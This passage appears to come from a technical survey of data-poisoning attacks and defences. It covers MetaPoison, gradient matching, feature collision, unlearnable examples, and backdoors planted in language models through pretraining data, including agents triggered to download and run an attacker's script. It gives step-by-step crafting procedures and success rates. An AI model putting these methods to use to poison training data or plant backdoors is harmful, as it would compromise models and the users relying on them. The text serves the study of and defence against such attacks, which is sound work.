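In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) poisoned deep networks trained from random weights, using altered training examples whose labels still looked correct. These clean-label attacks had previously worked only when the victim fine-tuned an already trained network. A typical attack subtly altered some of the dog images in the training set so that the network would label a particular bird as a dog.

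To compute the gradient, Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead. With w₀ for the current weights, w₁ and w₂ for the weights after each step, and β for the size of the change to the poison:

w₁ = w₀ − η · ∇L(w₀), w₂ = w₁ − η · ∇L(w₁)

x ← x − β · d(loss for the label "dog" on the target bird, at w₂)/dx

Both training steps include the poisons, so w₂ depends on x. The full procedure averages this calculation over many models:

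1. Train 24 surrogate models to different stages, from almost untrained to nearly finished.
2. Copy each model's weights, take two steps on the contaminated data and measure the loss for "dog" on the target bird.
3. Average the 24 losses, backpropagate through the two steps to the poisons' pixels, and adjust the pixels within the budget.
4. Give each surrogate one more pass through the training data, and restart any that has reached the final stage from new random weights.
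5. Repeat the process 60 times.

The budget allowed a change of up to 8 of 255 levels in each colour value and a slight shift in the image's colours. Crafting 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor.

Two steps are often enough because the effects of earlier pushes fade. In the one-weight model, two steps from the trained weight give 84% of the full derivative. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the estimate's error falls exponentially with the number of steps. They also argue that longer calculations accumulate rounding errors. But a deep network's loss may be almost flat in some directions. There the factor (1 − ηH) is close to 1, so the pushes hardly fade and two steps can miss most of their effect.

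For victims that fine-tuned a known network on CIFAR-10, about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 (0.05%) were enough for a 100% success rate. For victims that trained from scratch, the researchers crafted poisons for each of ten target images, trained six new networks on each set, and counted how often the target received the chosen wrong label. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. The success rate dropped most between 1% and 0.1%, though some attacks still worked at 0.01%, or five images. Overall accuracy barely changed until poisons made up 10% of the training set, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the smaller attacks.

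Huang and colleagues also altered images of birds so that the model would misclassify another bird. The attack succeeded in every trial, although they poisoned 10% of the training data. Someone could use such an attack to submit altered photographs of their own face so that a recognition system would later fail to identify them.

The most realistic test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without disclosing the network's design or the training method. Poisons crafted on a ResNet-20 network succeeded more than 15% of the time when they made up 0.5% of the training data. This rate includes any targets that a clean model would have mislabelled in the same way, so the poisons' own effect may be somewhat smaller.

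MetaPoison still has to run and differentiate the look-ahead steps on every surrogate. Gradient matching is a cheaper substitute that avoids unrolling.

### Differentiating a whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed exact gradients through complete training runs. They treated training as one long calculation from the data to the final model's loss. They called the gradient of that loss with respect to the training data or settings a metagradient. Storing every intermediate value in the calculation would take terabytes even for a simple digit-recognition network.

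Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the weights at a few points and reruns training from the nearest one whenever it needs the weights in between. It splits the run into segments, splits each segment again when the backward pass reaches it, and deletes saved weights it no longer needs. For a run of 10,000 steps split ten ways each time, it keeps roughly 40 sets of weights instead of 10,000 and takes about five times as many training steps as a normal run, plus the backward pass. The researchers fix the data order and every other random choice so that each rerun reproduces the original exactly. Unlike the 2017 method, REPLAY doesn't approximate earlier weights.

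Exact metagradients were not enough for an effective attack. With standard training methods, they were often infinite or useless for choosing a step, because a tiny change to the training images could change the final model erratically. The researchers therefore looked for training methods whose results changed more smoothly. Widening the network, shrinking its final outputs and moving a normalising operation ahead of each non-linear step helped. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

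Engstrom and colleagues then let an attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. At each step they trained a new model from random weights on reshuffled data and computed the metagradient of its validation loss. They then moved the poisons in the direction of the metagradient's sign, much as PGD moves an image. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, also limited to valid pixel values, lowered it by less than one percentage point.

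This makes it hard to argue that deep networks naturally resist attacks on their overall accuracy. But the attacker had more freedom than in MetaPoison. It could use any valid images as poisons and change their labels, so a person checking the data might well notice them. The attacker also knew the victim's training method, which the researchers had altered to make the gradient useful. When they put the same poisons into the training set of a standard network, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a smaller but still large drop.

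### Poisons that stay close to the clean data

Poisons that do the most damage are often unusual examples, which a defender may find and remove. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, included the risk of detection in the attacker's objective. They attacked regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class:

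A = α · (loss on clean validation data) − (1 − α) · R

R measures how suspicious the poisons look, and α sets how much the attacker cares about damage compared with stealth. To compute R, the researchers take the line fitted to the clean data, shift it up and down by σ, the standard deviation of the clean data's errors, and multiply the poisons' losses on the two shifted lines. For one poison with an error of e on the clean line, this gives:

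R = ¼(e² − σ²)²

The risk is zero when the poison is one standard deviation from the line, where many clean examples also lie. At three standard deviations, it is 64 times as high as on the line. Damage and risk can differ greatly in size, so the researchers rescale both so that α has a meaningful effect. They then differentiate through 30 to 100 training steps to get the gradient for each poison's inputs and label.

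The researchers tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with poison shares from 0% to 45%. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Stealthier poisons did less damage when there was no defence, but often not when there was one. Against attacks that mostly favoured stealth (α = 0.1), most of the defences made predictions worse than having no defence. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the smallest errors and discards the rest. Once enough poisons have pulled the fitted line towards themselves, clean examples can have the larger errors, and TRIM discards those instead. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to miss poisons at a share of about 24%, even though it had been given the exact number of poisons.

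The comparison may understate how well the defences work. Several of them need an estimate of the share of examples that are poisoned, and in the tests on real data the researchers set them to reject 40% of the examples regardless of the true share. When the true share is low, this discards many clean examples, which can itself make a model worse. Poisoning 20% or more of the data also requires a powerful attacker, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is plausible when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw.

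Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects examples that fall too far outside the expected range. It doesn't require an estimate of how much of the training data is poisoned. It did better than most of the other defences once the poisoned share exceeded 20–30%, but neural networks remained harder to protect than linear models.

### When the victim trains differently

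An attacker usually cannot choose the victim's starting weights, the order of its training data or its architecture. Each affects the path the weights take during training, so a poison crafted for one path may push the weights in a direction that doesn't help the attacker on another.

The one-weight model shows how much the starting point can matter. Using a two-step look-ahead, the gradient of the attacker's objective depends on the weight from which the two steps begin:

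| Starting weight | Gradient for the poison's input | Advice to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | Decrease it |
| 0 | +0.27 | Increase it |
| 0.833 (fully trained) | +0.35 | Increase it |

The gradient through a complete training run is +0.417, so the gradient from the first starting weight has the wrong sign. Averaging the gradients from all three starting weights gives +0.12, which is too small but has the right sign. MetaPoison uses 24 surrogate networks for this reason. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single network fitted that network's weights at that stage of training and failed to steer networks that started from new random weights.

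In the one-weight model the difference eventually disappears, because training reaches the same minimum from any starting weight. A deep network can finish each training run with quite different weights, so poisons crafted from one run's exact gradient may work poorly on the next. Engstrom and colleagues reduced this risk by changing the starting weights and data order before each update to the poisons.

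In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker lowered a digit classifier's accuracy only by choosing which examples it trained on first, without changing any image or label. The classifier still continued to learn during the five passes through the data.

Poisoned data can remain effective when a model is trained with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses poisoning as a defence, with an operator altering a physical system's data so that an intruder cannot learn an accurate model of it. The intruder's models were trained separately with their own seeds, and the crafted changes still degraded them more than random Gaussian noise of the same strength.

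A change of architecture can be harder to overcome. In the 2017 experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues, poisons crafted for one of two linear spam filters worked about as well on the other. In digit recognition, however, poisons crafted on logistic regression had no effect on the deep network. Those crafted on the deep network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label errors, which is unsurprising, since they had barely harmed even the network they were made for.

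MetaPoison's poisons transferred better, but the choice of surrogate mattered. Poisons crafted on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, while those crafted on VGG-13, an older design, succeeded much less often on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest that ResNet-20's normalising layers, which VGG-13 lacks, may have kept the poisons from fitting one network too closely. Changing the victim's learning rate, batch size or image cropping weakened the attack less.

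## Crafting poisons that imitate a chosen gradient or representation

MetaPoison differentiates through two training steps on each of 24 surrogate networks, and implicit differentiation involves an inverse Hessian. An attacker can avoid both by optimising a simpler objective instead of predicting the victim's training run. Computing this objective usually takes only one trained network.

To make a network classify a certain photograph of a bird as a dog, an attacker would ideally add a copy labelled "dog" to the training data, but anyone checking the data would notice the wrong label. The attacker therefore needs a real, correctly labelled photograph of a dog that affects training in much the same way as the mislabelled bird. The dog photograph can do this by having the same representation inside the network as the bird, or by producing the same weight gradient.

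### A nudge towards the target

The three-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1), gives the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) a score of 0.9 and outputs yes. Suppose the attacker wants it to output no (class 0) and can change each value of one class-0 training example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), by up to 0.1. Moving every value towards the target gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The table compares six training steps on the original example with six on the altered one, using a step size of 1 and no other training data.

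| | Original example | Nudged example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Distance from the target | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Dot product with the target | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Its own score before training | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Target's score after training | 0.23 | −0.03 |

Both versions lower the target's score, but only the nudged one changes the answer to "no". Each step lowers the score by p times the dot product, where p is the classifier's probability of "yes" on the training example. The nudge increases the dot product. It also makes the classifier start out wrong about the example, so p is larger and training makes a larger correction. A real training set would contain "yes" examples that counteract the poison, so a real attacker usually needs more than one.

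The weight gradient for a class-0 example is p times its input, so it points the same way as the input. Moving the example towards the target therefore also turns its gradient towards that of the mislabelled target. In a linear model the input is the representation, so copying the target's representation and copying its gradient amount to the same thing, except that an input can have the right direction and the wrong length. In a deep network this holds only for the last layer, because two images with the same representation there can still produce different gradients in earlier layers.

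### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, copied the target's representation. With t for the target image and b for an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the network to output, they looked for the image x that minimises:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the representation that the network's last layer receives. The first term moves the poison's representation towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison image looking like b. Each round of the search takes a gradient step on the pixels to reduce the first term, then moves the image part of the way back towards b.

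The researchers used the same dog-and-fish task on which Koh and Liang had flipped the predictions for 57% of test images by altering one training image. Adding one collision poison flipped the target's prediction in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. As in Koh and Liang's test, only the last layer was trained, and the attacker knew all the frozen layers. The last layer had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Fitting the poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, which usually put the target on the same side as the poison.

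A single poison failed when every layer could train. Shafahi's group altered a frog image so that its representation in a small CIFAR-10 network nearly matched an airplane's, then retrained the network with that image included. The last layer's boundary barely moved, but the earlier layers changed and moved the frog's representation back among the other frogs, leaving the airplane's where it was. The poison had exploited a flaw in how those layers processed images, and training on the poison corrected the flaw.

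To make the target and the poisons harder for the network to separate, the researchers blended the target into each poison at 30% opacity and made 50 poisons from different base images. This raised the success rate to about 60% for attacks meant to make the network classify a bird as a dog. Attacks on airplanes succeeded 70% of the time when the network had classified the airplane with low confidence, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random. The network still started from trained weights, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a network trained from scratch.

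Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network, because two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced Convex Polytope, a method that surrounds the target with several poisons. A linear classifier's score at a weighted average of several points is the same weighted average of their scores, so if training puts every poison on the "frog" side of the boundary, everything in the region they enclose, including the target, is on that side too.

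Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this search stops improving once the target is just inside the region, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. They aimed for the centre instead. With k poisons x₁ to xₖ, they minimised the following, summed over several surrogate networks:

‖f(t) − (1/k) · Σⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

Dividing by the size of the target's representation stops any one network from dominating the sum. Fixing every poison's share at 1/k also removes the slowest part of the earlier method, the search for the best shares, so crafting ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603. When victims fine-tuned all their layers, the new method's average success rate was about 27 percentage points higher. Poisons crafted from several photographs of the same object worked on 49.56% of new photographs of it when victims retrained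 only the last layer. This helps an attacker outside the laboratory, who can rarely predict the exact image a camera will take.

Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried to attack a victim's network without knowledge of it. They trained their own model on the mislabelled target, then crafted a poison that this model confidently classified under the attacker's label. They also kept the poison's representation close to the target's and far from that of its base image. They call the attack's effectiveness "guaranteed", but their argument is informal and assumes that the victim's network extracts features at least as well as the attacker's.

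Defenders can look for signs of collision. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains that poisoned frogs surrounding an airplane have representations far from those of ordinary frogs. A defender can compare each training example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours and discard examples that disagree with the majority. When Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 1% of a training set, this defence could remove every poison, but only by discarding 5% of the data, four-fifths of which was clean. The defence can also fail if the poisons outnumber the genuine examples of the target's class, because they then form the majority.

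### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, copied the gradient, including the parts that belong to the earlier layers. Let gₜ be the weight gradient for the target with the attacker's false label, and g_P the sum of the weight gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons to minimise:

B = 1 − (gₜ · g_P) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖g_P‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the three-input classifier, the nudge lowers B from 0.24 to 0.11.

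Aligned gradients work because the victim steps against whatever gradient the training data produce. Write g for that gradient, η for the step size and Lₜ for the loss on the target with the false label. After one training step:

Lₜ(w − ηg) ≈ Lₜ(w) − η · (gₜ · g)

If the dot product gₜ · g is positive, a small enough training step lowers the attacker's loss as well as the victim's. The victim is then training the network to misclassify the target, even though the target never appears in the training set. Gradient matching is roughly equivalent to MetaPoison with a look-ahead of one step instead of two. The attacker still needs the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x, which describes how each pixel changes a poison's gradient, but doesn't have to simulate further weight updates.

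Geiping's group proved a version of this for a whole training run. If the gradients stay aligned by at least some fixed amount and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. Better alignment allows larger steps. The proof does not guarantee that the target gets the wrong label at that point. It also assumes that the alignment lasts throughout training, but the attacker creates it at only one set of weights. In an experiment with a poisoned ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout. On clean data it became negative after the early stages, so ordinary training tended to increase the attacker's loss.

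The procedure for one target is:

1. Take one network trained on clean data, keep its weights fixed and compute gₜ.
2. Choose a small share of the training images from the class that the attacker wants the network to output, and add random changes within the budget.
3. Shift, crop or flip each image at random, as the victim's training software is likely to do, and compute g_P.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce B and return any that have left the budget. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 250 updates.
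5. Run the search from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

When the poisons were crafted without random shifts and flips, the attack succeeded every time against victims that trained on unaltered images but only 32.5% of the time against victims that shifted and flipped theirs. Including these changes during crafting raised the second figure to 91.25%. The attack matches only the direction of the gradients because their size varies greatly during training, although matching size as well worked better on some small, narrow networks.

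One comparison of objectives tested feature collision and Bullseye Polytope within the same procedure, training new CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned. It also included the original MetaPoison.

| Objective | Success on a 6-layer network, ε = 32/255 | Success on ResNet-18, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
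| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Copying the representation nearly stopped working on the deeper network, possibly because its many earlier layers can learn to separate the poisons from the target. But depth may not be the only factor. In an independent benchmark cited by Aghakhani's group, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time on networks trained from scratch on a reduced version of ImageNet, 12 percentage points more than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%.

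Geiping and colleagues calculated that MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, while gradient matching takes roughly one pass once the attacker has a trained network. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Gradient matching took less than four hours and could use a publicly available trained network. With 0.05% of the images altered, and each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255, it succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch.

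Its success still depends on the victim's design. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 at the same pixel budget, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, worked 45% of the time on new copies of that network but 8% of the time on VGG11. Crafting them on six networks of three designs raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. On Google's Cloud AutoML, poisons with a larger pixel budget of 32 levels put the attacker's label among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but made it the top answer in only one.

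Checking neighbours helps much less here, since the poisons don't have to be near the target. Geiping's group found that the poisons' representations were spread out like those of clean images, and filters did little better than guessing. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights and adds noise to the gradients, was the only defence that partly worked. However, getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

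### Making a whole dataset useless for training

Some researchers have used poisoning to protect data. Someone who publishes photographs may want people to see them without letting a company train a useful model on them. In this case, the owner poisons the data and can change every image, but has no control over the training.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) made images too easy to classify. They used PGD to lower the loss for the correct label, as a targeted attack does for a wrong label.

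In the three-input classifier, moving the "yes" example (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by 0.25 in this direction gives (0.75, 0.05, 0.45). The probability of "yes" rises from 0.711 to 0.870, and the weight gradient becomes about a third shorter, so the classifier learns less from the example. To keep the changes effective as a network learns, the researchers alternated between training the network for a few steps and updating the images, until the network made almost no errors on the altered set. A new network trained on these images can fit their labels by learning the added noise instead of the objects.

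Adding separate noise to each training image, with changes of at most 8/255, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.77% to 19.93%. Giving every image in a class the same noise lowered accuracy slightly more, but the shared pattern is easier to spot. For both kinds of noise, the effect on overall accuracy nearly disappeared once the victim had some clean data. With noise on 80% of the training images, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone.

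That is a failure only if the aim is to ruin the model. An owner who wants to keep their own images from being useful can still succeed. In one face-recognition test, researchers altered the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The trained system recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. It was much harder to stop a system from judging whether two photographs showed the same person, because it could use everyone else's pictures to learn how to compare faces.

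Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, moved the images in the opposite direction. They altered images with an ordinary deception attack against a network trained on clean data, then used them as training data with their original labels. With perturbations of size 8/255, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images had 6.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on images with random noise of the same size had 90.52% accuracy.

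The new network classified 99.99% of the altered images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Fowl's group explained that when the attack makes a dog look like a cat to the first network, it adds faint cat features to an image still labelled "dog". A second network learns to associate those features with dogs and then classifies real cats as dogs. Two results support this explanation. When the researchers pushed every image in a class towards the same wrong class, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they relabelled each altered image with the class the first network assigned to it, a test borrowed from Ilyas and colleagues, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

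Targeting a specific wrong class for each label mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. At 8/255, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and targeted attacks reduced it to 1.45%. Untargeted attacks tended to push images into a few classes, which may have made the added features less useful for telling labels apart and therefore easier for the new network to ignore.

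These attacks craft their noise on particular networks. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, looked for noise that would work on networks the attacker had never seen. They used a theoretical result about extremely wide networks, whose training follows a formula based on the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = average over random starting weights of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its weights. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one example moves the output for another. In the three-input classifier, it is the dot product of the inputs, which the nudge raised from 0.30 to 0.34. With this formula, an attacker can write the trained network's predictions in terms of the training images and use gradient steps to make those predictions worse, without training the network. Yuan and Wu reported that accuracy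 fell from 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10, and from 99% to 72% on a two-class version of ImageNet.

Later tests have been less favourable. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, compared eight kinds of protective noise on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50 for ordinary training and VGG19 for adversarial training at 4/255. These are five of them:

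| Noise | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 30.76% | 72.41% |
| Neural tangent attack | 55.32% | 83.41% |
| Deception attacks as training data | 76.56% | 85.11% |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 52.88% | 51.09% |
| One altered pixel, the same for each class | 32.21% | 12.20% |

The 76.56% for reused deception attacks is much higher than Fowl's 6.25%, possibly because the ResNet-50 was pretrained and may have started with useful features, while Fowl's networks started from random weights. Huang and Ma's group had also found this kind of noise ineffective when crafted separately for each image, but they used 20 PGD steps where Fowl's group used 250. The ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on such choices.

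Adversarial training is the most consistent defence against most of these attacks. The clean image lies within the perturbation budget of the altered one, so a network that learns to give the same label throughout that budget also labels the clean image correctly. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, while no other defence got above 25%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered this defence with noise that keeps the loss low even when the victim trains on adversarial examples. That noise remained effective in the 2026 comparison, where adversarial training on clean data would have given about 85% accuracy.

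Defences that need less computation may also be enough. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite work in which removing a simple linear pattern from images protected by the neural tangent attack raised a network's accuracy from 40.78% to 82.21%. Converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEG files also weakens many kinds of protective noise. Much of the noise encodes the label in a simple way, which makes it easy to detect. A logistic regression model could fit only 48.04% of the labels of clean CIFAR-10 training images, but 99.79% after the neural tangent attack and 99.98% for unlearnable examples. This test would miss autoregressive noise, for which the figure was 48.75%, almost the same as for clean images.

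### Teaching a language model a secret it never reads

Gradient matching also works on text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, June 2025) uses it to help the owner of a text dataset prove that someone trained a language model on that dataset. The owner invents a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and plants text in the dataset that teaches a model to connect them. If a model later produces the response to that prompt, it was almost certainly trained on the dataset.

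A developer can block a model from repeating its training text word for word, so the researchers crafted passages for the dataset that don't contain the secret sequence. They computed the weight gradient that would teach a trained model the response, then searched for passages whose gradient under ordinary next-token training pointed the same way. As in GBDA, they optimised probabilities over tokens and then drew real tokens from them.

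The crafted passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and checks how many tokens of the secret response are among its most likely predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random secret token would appear among an unrelated model's top 20 predictions about once in 2,457 tries. For a model with 1.4 billion weights and four secrets with five-token responses, the probability that a model that had not seen the data would produce a result at least as strong was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

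The passages also worked when the owner crafted them on a model of a different size. For a victim with 135 million weights, passages crafted on the 1.4-billion-weight model gave stronger evidence (a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹) than passages crafted on a model of the victim's own size (8 × 10⁻⁴). All the models used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so Bouaziz and colleagues do not know whether the method would work between models with different tokenisers.

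Filtering is the main obstacle. The crafted passages are strings of unrelated words, and a standard text-quality classifier marked every one as low quality. A developer who cleans the training data would probably remove them without knowing what they were for. The models were also small and trained on at most 10 billion tokens of poisoned data. They had none of the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and that training might weaken the secret.

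The same researchers warn that others could use crafted text to plant harmful behaviour. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (June 2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues showed that an attacker who contributes some of a language model's training data can also make the model memorise and reveal confidential records that other people contributed, even if the attacker has never seen those records. Differentially private training stopped the models from writing out the records directly, but the researchers could still recover them by other means unless the protection was strong enough to make the models much less useful.

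## Whether crafted contamination beats simple contamination

Gradient matching and feature collision are useful to attackers who can't submit the most direct poison, a copy of the target with the wrong label. In the three-input classifier, crafting makes a correctly labelled example more harmful, but still less harmful than the mislabelled copy it imitates. One training step with η = 0.6 on the mislabelled copy lowers the target's score by 0.162, compared with 0.117 for the same step on the nudged class-0 example and 0.086 on the original class-0 example.

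Crafting contamination is worth the effort mainly where someone would catch simple contamination, such as a mislabelled photograph. Text for training a language model usually has no separate label to check, so an attacker can just write what they want the model to learn.

### Crafted image poisons under tougher tests

By 2020, papers had reported high success rates for several crafted attacks, but each paper used its own networks, training methods and limits on the images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of the attacks and ran each one 100 times on randomly chosen targets. In settings close to the original ones, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. The other two attacks plant backdoors. One, which runs a deception attack on each poison image and then adds a small patch as the trigger, succeeded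 86% of the time. The hidden-trigger attack, which gives ordinary images the same representation as patched ones, succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates depended heavily on the victim. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped its training images, which is standard practice, feature collision fell to 51% and Convex Polytope to 19%. The hidden-trigger attack fell to 18% against a ResNet-18. Limiting changes to 8/255 also weakened every attack. Without that limit, some supposedly clean images were noticeably distorted.

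An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying all nine wrong labels for each photograph. They ran eight trials per label and poisoned 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every trial, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

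The researchers proposed four measures of how hard a target is to poison. None requires running an attack, and a higher value should mean a harder target.

| Measure | Meaning | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) | How often networks classify the target correctly, averaged over every stage of many clean training runs | Clean training runs and the true label |
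| Dominant prediction score | How often those networks give their most common answer | Clean training runs |
| Poisoning distance, δ | The smallest single step along the weight gradient that gives the target the attacker's label | A clean model |
| Budget bound, τ | A lower limit on the share of poisons needed to keep the weights at that point | A clean model and its training data |

For the three-input classifier, δ is 3.33, because a training step of that size on the mislabelled target lowers its score from 0.9 to zero. The reasoning behind τ is that clean data pull the weights back towards their old values, and the poisons have to cancel that pull.

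To test EPA, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks, picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and ran 72,000 attacks. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images of planes and 93.83% of the time on low-EPA ones. The second rate may overstate the attack's effect, since clean networks sometimes already gave these images the attacker's label. The researchers excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label from a later analysis for this reason. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on ten hard targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

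EPA is better at finding extreme cases than at predicting what will happen to a typical image. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, though it was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison with gradient matching. The other two measures, δ and τ, also predict which wrong label will be easiest to produce. Each ranked the easiest and hardest labels correctly for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

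Neither study tested plain mislabelled images alongside the crafted ones. Both give good reason to distrust a single headline success rate, but they don't show how much of that success comes from the crafting.

### Poisons that anyone could write

Attackers can do a lot to language models without computing a gradient. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

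The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

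The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean data. Another likely reason comes from the weight gradient. Suppose the three-input classifier had a fourth input that was zero in every clean example. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so clean training would never change the fourth weight, however many clean examples there were, and a few poisons could set it freely. A rare trigger phrase is much like that fourth input. By contrast, if a poison targets an ordinary photograph of a bird, training on clean photographs of birds counteracts it.

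The comparison isn't exact, because a deep network uses the same weights for many inputs. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. When they fine-tuned existing models, the attack's success similarly depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

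Hu, Hu and colleagues, from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

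A language model wrote the poisoned documents, varying the topic and style. Each document, such as a changelog or a forum answer, stated as fact that the trigger called for the attacker's command. The documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. The researchers then put the models through clean instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

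| Model size (weights) | Path trigger: any of 32 attempts | Path trigger: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The much-quoted 92.7% counts a request as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against many users, but in a single attempt the agent produced the command about half the time. The test requests may also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. Requests with the path trigger asked the agent to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, so a download was a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers removed requests to download or install anything.

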